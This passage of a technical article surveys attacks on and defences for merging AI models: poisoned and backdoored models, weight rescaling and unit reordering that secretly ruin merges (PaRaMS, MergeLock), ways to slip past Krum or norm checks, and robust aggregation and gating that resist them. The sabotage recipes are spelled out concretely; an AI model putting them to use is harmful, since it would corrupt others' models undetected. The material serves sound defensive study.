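In November 2026, the Japanese news site Gigazine reported that a researcher had scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five models advertised as uncensored. The malware ran through the chat template, the text that formats conversations for the model, and again did not depend on the parameters.

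Changing a model's behaviour through training is also cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, got a public model to write code that attackers could exploit. The experiment took ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100, but it did not involve merging.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often malicious merges happen. Sabotage is easy to mistake for an ordinary failure, such as those Lee and colleagues saw in merges of honest models. A successful backdoor would leave normal performance almost unchanged. Scanners can recognise malicious code in a model file, but a maliciously chosen parameter is harder to recognise because it is one number among billions.

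## Averages that resist outliers

Statisticians have long had ways to average numbers so that a few extreme values cannot dominate, and researchers in distributed training have extended these methods, called robust aggregation, to vectors with millions of entries. In a merge, they use only the parameters of the contributed models, so they need no test data, but several require a limit on the number of malicious contributors.

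### Screening and clipping

The simplest protection is to check each file before merging. The formats that store parameters can hold infinity and a marker for "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Any sum that includes this marker is also not a number, so one such entry ruins the merged parameter at that position, whatever the model's coefficient. A program can find infinities and these markers in one pass and reject the file. This check should be run even before merging with a median, because the marker can disrupt the sorting used to find the median.

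A second check uses the length, or norm, of each task vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Bui, Le Van and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space*, measured this for seven image tasks on two sizes of CLIP. Averaged over layers, the task vectors were 0.55% to 0.81% as long as the base model's parameter vector, and for each model size the longest was less than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Someone merging models could reject any whose norm is, say, 20 times the group's median. The limit must be high enough to accept honest models like those Yoshida and colleagues trained at a high learning rate, whose task vectors were 5 to 7 times as long as the rest.

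An extreme entry can have little effect on the norm of the whole model. A vector with a billion entries of size 0.001 has a norm of about 31.6. Changing one entry to 10, which is 10,000 times the usual size, raises the norm by only 5%. Whoever merges the models should therefore also check the largest entry.

Norm clipping shortens a long vector instead of rejecting it. For a task vector τ and a chosen limit C,

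clipped vector = τ × min(1, C/‖τ‖)

Clipping shortens any task vector longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). In an equal average of n models, no contributor can then add a vector longer than C/n. This weakens the attack in which one contributor cancels seven perpendicular task vectors with a vector 2.6 times as long as each of them. Clipping every vector to the length of the honest ones preserves 62% of the honest sum. But clipping doesn't change a harmful vector of ordinary length, and backdoored models often have one.

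Centred clipping measures length from an estimate of the centre, v, instead of from zero. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, gives the update, which the server repeats several times:

new v = v + Σ αᵢ(τᵢ − v) × min(1, C/‖τᵢ − v‖)

Here αᵢ is the weight of model i. Malkani chose C by starting from the typical distance of honest updates and adjusting it on validation data. Someone merging models without known honest models or validation data has to guess C.

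### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median sorts the contributed values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the two middle ones if the number of values is even. The median of 0.021, 0.019, 0.020, 0.022 and 1000 is 0.021, and it would be the same if the last value were a billion. Blanchard and colleagues note that when honest contributors are in the majority, the median always lies between values they contributed.

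The trimmed mean removes the b largest and b smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = sum of the remaining values / (n − 2b)

With b = 1, the rule removes 0.019 and 1000 from the example, leaving an average of (0.020 + 0.021 + 0.022)/3 = 0.021. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short proof that the rule needs no limit on the size of bad values. Suppose at most b values are bad. A bad value larger than every honest one must be among the b largest, so the rule removes it. Similarly, a bad value smaller than every honest one must be among the b smallest, so the rule removes it too. Any bad value that remains therefore lies within the range of the honest values.

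### The geometric median

The median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately. The geometric median treats each model as one point in space and finds the point y with the smallest total distance to all of them:

geometric median = the y that minimises ‖y − v₁‖ + ‖y − v₂‖ + … + ‖y − vₙ‖

For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In more dimensions, we can picture each model pulling y toward itself. In a plain average, the pull grows with distance, so a faraway model has the most influence. In the geometric median, every model pulls equally hard, regardless of its distance.

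If four honest models with two parameters each are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a malicious one is at (1000, 0), the average of all five is (200, 0) and the geometric median is about (0.58, 0). Moving the malicious model to (1,000,000, 0) hardly changes the geometric median.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) gives a general bound. Let D be the distance from the geometric median to the honest average, and let a be the average distance of the honest models from their own average. If B of the n models are bad, then

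D ≤ 2a × (n − B)/(n − 2B)

Moving from the honest average to the geometric median increases the distance to the honest models by at least D − 2a on average and reduces the distance to each bad model by at most D. The geometric median has the smallest total distance to all the models, so the total increase cannot exceed the total reduction. Therefore (n − B)(D − 2a) ≤ B × D, which rearranges to the bound. With one bad model among five, D is at most 2.67a. In the example, a is 1 and D is 0.58.

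The geometric median has no general formula, so a computer has to approximate it in repeated steps. *SpectralKrum* (2025), a paper on federated learning, lists this as a drawback for large networks. This drawback matters less in a merge, which usually happens once.

### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the submitted vectors unchanged. Each vector gets a score:

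score of Vᵢ = sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

Here f is the largest number of bad vectors the server is meant to withstand, and the server selects the vector with the lowest score. For the five values above and f = 1, each score counts the two nearest neighbours. The values 0.020 and 0.021 each score 2 millionths, 0.019 and 0.022 each score 5 millionths, and 1000 scores about two million. The server breaks the tie by choosing the contributor listed first, here the one who submitted 0.021.

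Krum's guarantee holds only if the number of contributors, n, exceeds 2f + 2, where f is the number of bad models, so tolerating one bad model requires at least five contributors. Up to f of a vector's n − f − 2 neighbours may be bad, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones. The condition keeps this number above zero, so Krum can select a bad vector only if it is close to some honest vector. Many real groups are too small to meet this condition. Malkani notes that the seven medical collaborations in a standard benchmark have between two and six members.

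Returning a single vector wastes the others, so practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. It had no proven guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They build on a measure that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced. For a given set of inputs, consider the ratio

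squared distance from the rule's output to the honest average / average squared distance of the honest models from their own average

The robustness coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take for any honest and bad inputs. A coefficient of 4 means that the output is never further from the honest average than twice the typical honest deviation. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For MultiKrum with m = n − f, Bareilles and colleagues prove that the coefficient is at most

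(n − f)/(n − 2f) × [√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f)]²

or (n − f)/(n − 2f) × (√2 + 1)², whichever is smaller. The second expression is also their new limit for Krum. Together with their lower limits, the formulas give these ranges for one bad model:

| Rule | Five models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 to 7.8 | 0.8 to 6.6 |
| MultiKrum | 1.3 to 4.4 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Least possible for any rule | 0.33 | 0.13 |

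Their version of the score counts one more neighbour than the 2017 version. The guarantee requires only n > 2f, so it covers one malicious model among three, although the limit in that case, 9.7, is weak.

MultiKrum has a practical flaw that the median and the trimmed mean do not share. When two models have almost equal scores, a tiny change can swap one for the other in the selection. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) shows that the average then jumps by the difference between the two models divided by m, however small the change. Even a rounding difference between two computers can cause this, so partners who each compute the merge may end up with different models.

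### Weights that shrink as models disagree

Bui and colleagues arrive at a resistant average from another direction, by asking when a plain average is the best estimate. They treat each task vector θᵢ as noisy evidence about a shared vector ζ, which the merge is meant to find. Each model contributes an energy, a penalty that is low when ζ fits that model well, and the merged vector is the ζ with the lowest total. If the deviations follow the Gaussian bell curve with equal spread in all directions, the energy is

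Eᵢ = ½‖ζ − θᵢ‖²

The total is lowest where its slope is zero. There the differences ζ − θᵢ add up to zero, which happens only when ζ is the plain average. The average is therefore the best estimate if the deviations are Gaussian, in which case very large ones almost never occur.

To check whether real merges behave this way, the researchers combined seven fine-tuned CLIP models by several methods and computed

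rᵢ = (ζ − θᵢ) · θᵢ

The dot product measures how far the merged vector has drifted from a task vector along that task vector's own direction. Large values were much more common than a fitted Gaussian predicted. A Cauchy distribution, which has a similar hump but far heavier tails, matched better. They therefore replaced the Gaussian energy with

Eᵢ = log(1 + rᵢ²/γ²)

where γ sets how large a deviation counts as ordinary. In the resulting calculation, each model has the weight

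uᵢ = 1/(rᵢ² + γ²)

The algorithm computes the weights from a current guess for ζ, solves for a better guess and repeats. A model's pull is proportional to rᵢ times its weight. With γ = 1, this product is 0.5 at a deviation of 1, about 0.1 at 10 and about 0.001 at 1000. A distant model therefore pulls less than a near one, whereas in the geometric median both pull equally.

The Cauchy-based merge was more accurate than simple merging in every test, though by only about 4 points on the eight language tasks:

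| Test | Plain average (%) | Task arithmetic (%) | Best other merging method (%) | Cauchy-based merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 image tasks, smaller CLIP | 64.0 | 67.9 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| 13 image tasks, smaller CLIP | 65.2 | 66.4 | 69.9 | 78.0 |
| 13 image tasks, larger CLIP | 71.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| 8 language tasks, Flan-T5-base | 78.2 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| School maths problems, three 7B models | 40 | 46 | 46 | 62 |

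In the last test, the merged model beat all three original models, the best of which scored 58%. The researchers chose γ and the other settings by searching for the best validation results, which requires labelled examples.

None of these experiments included a hostile model. The proof that the algorithm converges to one answer assumes that task vectors have limited length, and the evidence for this assumption is the short task vectors of the honest models described above. The energy also does not penalize length when all the task vectors are perpendicular. Let ζ be their sum. Then ζ − θᵢ contains only the other vectors, so its dot product with θᵢ is zero, and every energy is as low as it can be, regardless of the vectors' lengths. An extreme vector in a direction that no other model uses could therefore be merged at full size without raising any energy, and the merger would still need a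 norm check to stop it.

### Three hospitals and a geometric median

*Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (Saha, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used the geometric median to merge models from three British hospitals. Each hospital trained its model on ultrasound videos of healthy fetal hearts so that it would flag abnormal ones. Privacy rules prevented the hospitals from pooling their videos, so the researchers merged the models instead.

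They computed the geometric median θ* of the three models and gave each model θᵢ a weight that falls with its distance from θ*:

weight of model i = exp(−λ‖θᵢ − θ*‖)

They then divided each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. On test videos from the same hospitals, the merged model reached an average F1 score of 83.9, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. A plain average scored 79.9, TIES 74.6, and a model trained on all the hospitals' videos together 83.6. At two further hospitals, the merged model's average accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 63.3% for the best single-hospital model. Those two tests contained 29 and 18 videos, so one video changes a hospital's accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

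The outliers in this study came from differences between hospitals, such as their scanners, and the researchers did not test an attacker. The published formulas suggest that an attacker could do damage. The researchers set λ to 0.005. At that setting, if two models lie very close to θ* and the third differs from it by 1000 in a single parameter, the third model's share is 0.34%, which still moves the merged parameter by 3.4. A difference of 200 is worse because the model's share is 16%, which moves the parameter by 31.

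A further step in the method replaces some parameters with those of θ*, but it does not catch extreme values either. It keeps any parameter whose size is at least a small fraction (0.01 or 0.1) of its distance from θ*. A value of 1000 easily passes, and only values close to zero fail.

### When each model changes different weights

Krum's original guarantee assumes that honest workers all estimate the same gradient and that their estimates vary little relative to the gradient's length. Specialist models in a merge do not agree in this way.

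Suppose five specialists each raise a different parameter by 0.5 and leave the other four alone. In every position, four values are 0 and one is 0.5, so the median is 0. The merged model is the base model, and every skill is gone. Now add a sixth contributor who puts 1000 into a sixth parameter that nobody else changed. Working through the rules, with one assumed bad model where a rule needs that number, gives these changes to the base model:

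| Rule | Five specialists | The same five and the extreme model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.1 in all five positions | 0.083 in the five, 167 in the sixth |
| Median or trimmed mean | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
| Geometric median | 0.1 in all five | 0.1 in the five, about 0.09 in the sixth |
| Krum | 0.5 in one position, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 in one position, 0 elsewhere |
| MultiKrum (m = n − 1) | 0.125 in four, 0 in the fifth | 0.1 in the five, 0 in the sixth |

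Krum keeps only one specialist. MultiKrum gives the ideal result when the extreme model is present, but drops an honest specialist when it is absent. The geometric median does well in both cases. *SpectralKrum* points out that when honest updates form clusters, the geometric median can be a compromise that matches no contributor. This slows learning in federated training, but it matters less when merging specialists, because any such merge is a compromise.

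Real fine-tuning usually changes far more than one parameter in five, and the changes overlap, so a median would keep some of them. It would still lose large changes that only one model made, which TIES-Merging is designed to preserve.

Allouah and colleagues propose a preparatory step that helps here, called nearest neighbour mixing. It replaces each vector with the average of its n − f closest vectors, itself included, before any other rule runs. With the six models above and f = 1, the extreme model is too far away to be among any specialist's five closest vectors, so each specialist's vector becomes the average of all five specialists. The coordinate-wise median of the mixed vectors is then 0.1 in the five positions and 0 in the sixth.

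A contributor can also exploit this reliance on distance without submitting large values. Suppose the contributor submits an unchanged copy of the base model, whose task vector is zero, instead of the extreme model. The copy's squared distance to each specialist is 0.25, while the squared distance between any two specialists is 0.5. Krum with f = 1 adds up each model's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, so the copy scores 0.75 and each specialist scores 1.25. Krum selects the copy because it has the lowest score, and the merge contains none of the five skills.

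The proven guarantees do not rule out such results, because they limit the error only relative to how much the honest models differ. Suppose one model is bad, and the honest task vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long. Even with the lowest coefficient any rule can have, 1/(n − 2), where n is the number of models, the permitted error equals the length of the honest average, so a rule that returned the base model would satisfy the guarantee.

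### Honest models that look like attackers

Allouah and colleagues write that when contributors' data differ, a server can hardly distinguish a bad participant from an honest one with unusual data. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) makes the same point about language models that pass each other their internal states. An honest specialist may be an outlier because it had information the others did not. That information may be the reason for including the model in a merge.

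Malkani measured which participants lose influence under these rules in medical collaborations. The study compared eight rules on data from four hospitals with heart patients, six regions with breast cancer patients and six centres with images of skin lesions, in 54,214 training runs. When every participant was honest, the unweighted median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping all reduced the influence of the participant that sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data, this was the Swiss hospital, which had 6% of the training records. In the other two collaborations, larger institutions tended to lose influence. The experiments used small models and repeated rounds of training, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a single merge.

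Giving larger contributors more weight creates another risk. One skin-lesion centre held 53.4% of the training images. With weights proportional to data, the weighted median equals that centre's value because the centre has more than half the weight. When that centre was the attacker, the rules that depend on such weights lost 16 to 25 percentage points to the attack. Merging models with a weighted median has the same problem when one model's coefficient is above one half.

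Malkani also separated the harm done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest contribution. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, the missing data accounted for 7.5 to 10.4 points of the drop under the rules that count contributors equally, and the attack itself for 2.3 to 3.8. Someone who excludes a malicious model from a merge should likewise expect to lose the skill it was advertised as having, unless another model has it.

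### Guessing the number of bad models

The trimmed mean, Krum and MultiKrum all require the user to assume a number of bad contributors, b. If that number is too low, the protection can fail completely. For example, with four honest values near 0.02, two bad values of 1000 and b = 1, the trimmed mean removes only one of the bad values and returns about 250.

Guessing high is safer but costs accuracy. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that if f of n participants are bad and the server allows for g of them, where g is at least f, the best achievable robustness coefficient grows in proportion to

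g/(n − f − g)

With 16 honest participants, this is 0.07 when the server allows for one bad participant and 0.78 when it allows for seven.

Their experiment trained an image classifier with 16 participants and a trimmed mean. The bad participants sent random noise. The task has ten classes, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy:

| Bad participants allowed for | None bad, very different data (%) | None bad, similar data (%) | Four bad, very different data (%) | Four bad, similar data (%) |
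|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Allowing for seven attackers when there were none reduced performance by 2.4 points with similar data and 22.2 points with very different data. Merging specialist models is closer to the second case, so overestimating the number of attackers can do more harm there than in typical federated learning.

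An attacker can stay within the limits the rule enforces, so even a correct count does not make the result safe. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 11% to 75%, using updates designed to look ordinary. Their attack built up small deviations over many rounds, but a contributor to a merge usually gets only one attempt.

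## Models that work alone but ruin a merge

A malicious model can match a benign one on every test of its own behaviour and still ruin any average that includes it. This is possible because merging averages the models' parameters rather than their outputs, and many different settings of a network's parameters, even ones far apart, compute exactly the same function.

### Rescaling an attention layer

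Most language models, and many image models such as CLIP, are transformers, a type of network that relies on attention layers. An attention layer sets how much each word in a text draws on each of the others. It multiplies one word's vector x by a query matrix Q and another word's vector y by a key matrix K, then takes the dot product:

attention score = (xQ) · (yK)

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%.

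Suppose a contributor multiplies the query matrix Q by 100 and divides the key matrix K by 100. The two changes cancel in the product, so the attention scores and the model's outputs stay the same. If someone then averages this model with an unaltered copy, the averaged query matrix is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5 times the original, and the averaged key matrix is (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505 times the original. The attention scores are therefore 50.5 × 0.505 ≈ 25.5 times their original size.

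Softmax magnifies differences between scores, so this does a lot of damage. If two words score 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If they score 25.5 and 0, the first word gets almost 100%.

For any factor c, averaging the altered model with one unaltered copy multiplies the scores by

(c + 1)²/(4c)

This factor is only 1.125 when c is 2, but about c/4 when c is large. Adding honest models helps, but with one altered model among ten and c = 100, the scores are still 9.8 times too large.

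The same trick can work without large numbers. If c is −1, the contributor flips the sign of every entry in both matrices, and the outputs again stay the same. But averaging each matrix with its unaltered copy gives zero, so every attention score is zero and the merged layer weights every word equally.

### Reordering hidden units

Transformers also contain feed-forward layers. Each hidden unit in these layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and multiplies the result by its output weights. A contributor can swap two units in the same layer, along with all their weights, without changing what the layer computes.

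In this toy layer with two inputs, each unit passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise:

| Layer | Unit 1: input weights | Unit 1: output weight | Unit 2: input weights | Unit 2: output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 1) | −3 |
| Reordered | (0, 1) | −3 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

For the input (2, 1), the original and reordered layers both output 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 3. The averaged layer outputs 0 for every input. The reordered layer contains the same numbers as the original, so it has the same norm and largest entry.

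A contributor can thus easily give a fine-tuned model the same mismatch that ruins averages of networks trained separately from scratch.

### PaRaMS and other owner protections

*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) turns these changes into a tool called PaRaMS, meant to let companies publish a fine-tuned model without letting others merge its skills into their own models. PaRaMS reorders the hidden units in the feed-forward layers to move the parameters as far as possible from the base model's. In the attention layers, it multiplies the query matrices by random factors and divides the key matrices by the same factors. It does the same to another pair of matrices, which carry the content that attention selects. Protecting a small CLIP model took 57 seconds, while fine-tuning it took about two and a half hours.

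The protected model computes the same function as the unprotected one, so its accuracy does not change. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 to recognise emotions in text, and it scored 99.8% with or without protection. After merging with a general instruction-following model, the unprotected version scored 97.6% on the same task and the protected version scored 21.4%.

The merged model also fails at the other model's task. An ordinary merge of two CLIP models, one for car types and one for aerial scenes, scored 70.3% on cars and 94.2% on scenes. When the car model was protected, the merge scored 0.5% on cars and 2.1% on scenes, about as well as random guessing among 196 car types and 45 scene types.

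Either change is enough to ruin a merge. In merges of a larger CLIP model, average accuracy was 10.9% with rescaling alone, 5.9% with reordering alone and 5.0% with both. Reordering did more harm than rescaling, although it introduced no unusual values.

A later paper, *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), measured a much weaker effect. Merges with a PaRaMS-protected model still averaged 63.4% on that model's task, compared with 84.5% without protection. On handwritten digits, they still scored 96.0%. But *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* measured an average of about 6% with protection, using the same CLIP model, the same eight tasks and task arithmetic. The two groups may have implemented PaRaMS differently.

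MergeLock, a later scheme from *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), changes the attention layers more thoroughly. It replaces the simple factors with random invertible matrices, which mix, reorder and stretch the dimensions all at once. A second matrix reverses the effect, so the outputs again stay the same. On one task, the query and key matrices of an ordinary fine-tuned model were on average 0.3 away from the base model's. PaRaMS increased this distance to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3.

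The extra distance made little difference to the merge because PaRaMS had already ruined it. When Wang and colleagues merged a scene-recognition model with each of seven others in turn, average accuracy was 78.1% without protection, 5.9% with PaRaMS and 3.8% with MergeLock. MergeLock's main advantage seemed to be that it was harder to undo. When they tried to realign the models before merging, accuracy recovered to 77.8% for PaRaMS but only to 5.4% for MergeLock. However, for MergeLock they tried only rotations, which cannot reverse a stretch.

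### How aligning the parameters restores the merge

In June 2026, *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* showed that a more flexible alignment defeats both schemes. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning changes a model very little. Let B be a weight matrix of the base model, τ the change from fine-tuning and P the owner's secret matrix. Then

protected weights = (B + τ)P = BP + τP

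The second term is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the first, so the protected weights are nearly BP. Since B is public, anyone can look for the matrix T that brings the protected weights closest to it:

T = the matrix that minimises ‖(protected weights)T − B‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution. T is close to the inverse of P, so multiplying the protected weights by T removes most of the disguise.

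Rescaling a model's weights to bring them close to the base weights can remove extreme values, but it can also remove part of the change from fine-tuning. For example, suppose two base weights are (3, 4), fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4), and the owner multiplies them by 100 to get (310, 400). The single multiplier that brings these closest to (3, 4) is about 0.00988, which gives (3.06, 3.95) instead of the fine-tuned (3.1, 4).

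The paper proves that the error in the attention weights is never larger than the task vector. The alignment could erase everything fine-tuning changed in those layers and still satisfy this bound, so the measured accuracy is better evidence that it works.

The method undoes a reordering by comparing each hidden unit's weights with those of every unit in the base model, then finding the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. This matching recovers the original order exactly if the task vector is short enough compared with the differences between the base model's units.

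The researchers protected one model at a time, merged it with unprotected ones by task arithmetic, and tested the result on the protected model's task. These are the average scores:

| Base model and tasks | No protection | PaRaMS | PaRaMS, restored | MergeLock | MergeLock, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, 8 image tasks | 67.2 | 5.5 | 66.4 | 5.1 | 66.4 |
| Larger CLIP, 8 image tasks | 84.6 | 6.1 | 82.7 | 4.3 | 82.7 |
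| Qwen2-7B, 3 text-generation tasks | 49.1 | 3.1 | 48.9 | 2.3 | 49.0 |
| GPT-2, 7 text-classification tasks | 68.8 | 51.4 | 67.2 | 54.8 | 67.4 |

The restored scores for the two schemes are nearly identical because P cancels out of the solution for the attention weights. A more complicated secret matrix therefore gives no extra protection. Combining PaRaMS and MergeLock did not help either, and the restored score on the smaller CLIP was again 66.4.

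The researchers aligned every model before merging, without knowing which one was protected. This did practically no harm to the unprotected models. On the smaller CLIP, their average accuracy was 88.8% before and after alignment. Someone merging models could therefore align all of them as a precaution, if they have the base model.

Restoration works less well when the owner has changed the structure of the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, rotated the query and key matrices and replaced part of each feed-forward layer with a polynomial approximation. The alignment study replaced these feed-forward layers with the base model's, which discards the fine-tuned changes in them. On the smaller CLIP model, this raised the score from 29.3 to 60.8, still 6.4 points below an ordinary merge.

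The alignment study also proposes a stronger protection, in which the owner pushes the attention weights away from the base model's during fine-tuning until the distance is at least 5% of the base weights' length, and then applies a secret matrix. On the smaller CLIP, the protected models alone averaged 88.1%, compared with 88.8% for ordinary ones, but alignment restored their merges only to 27.4%.

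### What can catch these models before and after merging

Testing a model alone cannot reveal an exact rescaling or reordering, however many examples the test includes, because neither changes the model's outputs. Someone who picks models by their benchmark scores could therefore choose one that will ruin the merge.

Checking the norm of the weights can detect a rescaling by 100, but not a reordering or a flipped sign, which leave the norm unchanged. Checking the norm of the task vector should detect all three. Flipping the signs of a weight matrix gives a task vector about twice as long as the base weights. Reordering the hidden units gives one about √2 (1.4) times as long if their weights are largely unrelated. In the CLIP measurements by Bui and colleagues, honest task vectors were less than 1% as long as the base model's parameter vector, so both changes would stand out.

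Rejecting a model with a long task vector also means losing its skill, whereas alignment can remove the extreme values and keep most of the skill. For attention weights, least squares limits how far the aligned weights can be from the base weights B. Setting T to zero would leave a distance of ‖B‖, and the best T cannot do worse, so the distance is at most ‖B‖ however large the submitted values are. This limit is still far larger than the changes made by honest fine-tuning, and it does not apply to feed-forward layers, where matching only reorders the units and leaves a value of 1000 unchanged.

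A model can also fail in a merge without any rescaling or reordering. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, trained models to work only when their task vector enters at full strength. During training, they rewarded low error at a coefficient of 1 and high error at other coefficients:

training objective = error at coefficient 1 − λ × error at a random other coefficient

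λ balances the two aims. Averaging usually shrinks each task vector, which moves the model away from the one setting where it works. There is no secret matrix for alignment to reverse, and the objective does not directly require large parameters.

Jang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the smaller CLIP this way. The models averaged 87.4% alone, compared with 87.6% for ordinary ones. But a task arithmetic merge that included one of them averaged only 28.5%, even with the best coefficient found on validation data. An ordinary merge averaged 50.0%, and the base model averaged 42.5%.

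Using data to set a separate weight for each model did not solve the problem either. In tests with adapters, one such merging method often gave the protected adapter at least as much weight as an ordinary one, and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 32.3%. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the technique to disrupt others' merges, and suggest that owners label protected models as intended for standalone use.

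A malicious contributor would leave out that label, so the merged model itself has to be tested and compared with the base model.

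## How learned gates shut a model out of a merge

Testing a merged model can reveal that something is wrong, but whoever merges the models must still find the harmful one and remove it. Learned gates are meant to do both automatically. A gate is a multiplier, usually between 0 and 1, on one contributed model or one of its layers. Training adjusts the gates to reduce the merged model's error on examples supplied by whoever merges the models, so the gate on a harmful model should fall towards 0.

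### Soft merging

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Merging*, freeze the contributed models and learn only gates of this kind. Their main concern is performance. Training often ends in a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves although better settings exist elsewhere, and averaging several such networks gives poor results. They present soft merging as a fast way to combine these networks, or selected parts of them, and claim that it also makes merging more robust to malicious models with extreme parameter values.

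Soft merging uses the gate from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017). The derivations below use the gate's published mathematics, not results from soft merging's experiments.

Freezing the models' weights lets a gate of exactly 0 remove a bad model completely. If the merger trained the weights too, the honest models' weights could shift to compensate for the bad ones, and traces of the bad model would remain after its removal. Training only the gates also takes little compute, because a merge of five models may need only five learned numbers.

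Gating loses some accuracy because a gated merge can only be a weighted combination of the submitted models. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) compares learning the coefficients with training the merged weights directly, and finds that direct training consistently does better. The gain depends on reaching weights that no combination of the task vectors can produce.

### How the hard concrete gate works

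To remove unneeded parts of a network during training, Louizos and colleagues added a penalty for every nonzero parameter. But training follows slopes, and an on/off switch has none, because a small change in its setting usually changes nothing. They therefore used a random gate, drawn from what they call the hard concrete distribution, that is often exactly 0 or 1 but can take any value in between.

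Each gate has one learned number, log α. The higher it is, the more open the gate. For every training step, the computer draws a value for the gate as follows:

1. It draws a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. It computes s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. It stretches the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2 × s − 0.1.
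4. It clips the stretched value, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The temperature β controls how strongly the draws cluster near the two ends. Louizos and colleagues set it to 2/3. *DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, November 2026) still used the same three constants when it applied the gate to compress large language models.

Without the stretch, the gate could never be exactly 0, because a sigmoid only approaches 0. The stretch extends the range below 0, and the clipping sets all negative values to exactly 0.

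The probability that a gate is open, meaning above 0, has a simple formula. The stretched value is positive when s is above 0.1/1.2, or 1/12. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into a condition on u:

log u − log(1 − u) > −(log α + β log 11)

For a uniform u, the probability that the left side exceeds −x is sigmoid(x). Therefore

probability that the gate is open = sigmoid(log α + β log 11)

With β = 2/3, the second term is about 1.6. Because this probability changes smoothly with log α, training can reduce it by following its slope. The total that training minimises is

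error of the merged model + λ × sum of the gates' probabilities of being open

where λ sets how strongly the penalty favours closed gates.

After training, the merger needs one fixed value for each gate. Louizos and colleagues leave out the random number and the temperature:

final gate = 1.2 × sigmoid(log α) − 0.1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

### A worked example

Suppose training has lowered a malicious model's log α to −3. The sigmoid of −3 is 0.047. Stretching gives 1.2 × 0.047 − 0.1 = −0.043, and clipping raises this to 0. A weight of one million in that model then adds nothing to the final merge. An ordinary sigmoid gate would stay at 0.047 and let 47,000 through.

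During training, the same gate is at least partly open with probability sigmoid(−3 + 1.6), or about 20%, and fully open in about 1% of draws. A draw of u = 0.5 leaves it shut, while u = 0.9 gives a gate value of 0.18, which lets about 177,000 of the million into the network for that step.

Other values of log α give these results:

| log α | Open in training draws (%) | Final gate | Passes from a weight of 1,000,000 | Passes with an ordinary sigmoid |
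|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| −2 | 40 | 0.043 | 43,000 | 119,000 |
| −2.4 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 83,000 |
| −3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 47,000 |
| −5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6,700 |

Any log α below about −2.4 gives a final gate of exactly 0. An ordinary sigmoid would need a log α of about −20.7 to reduce a parameter value of one million to 0.001, and an even lower one if a contributor submitted a larger value.

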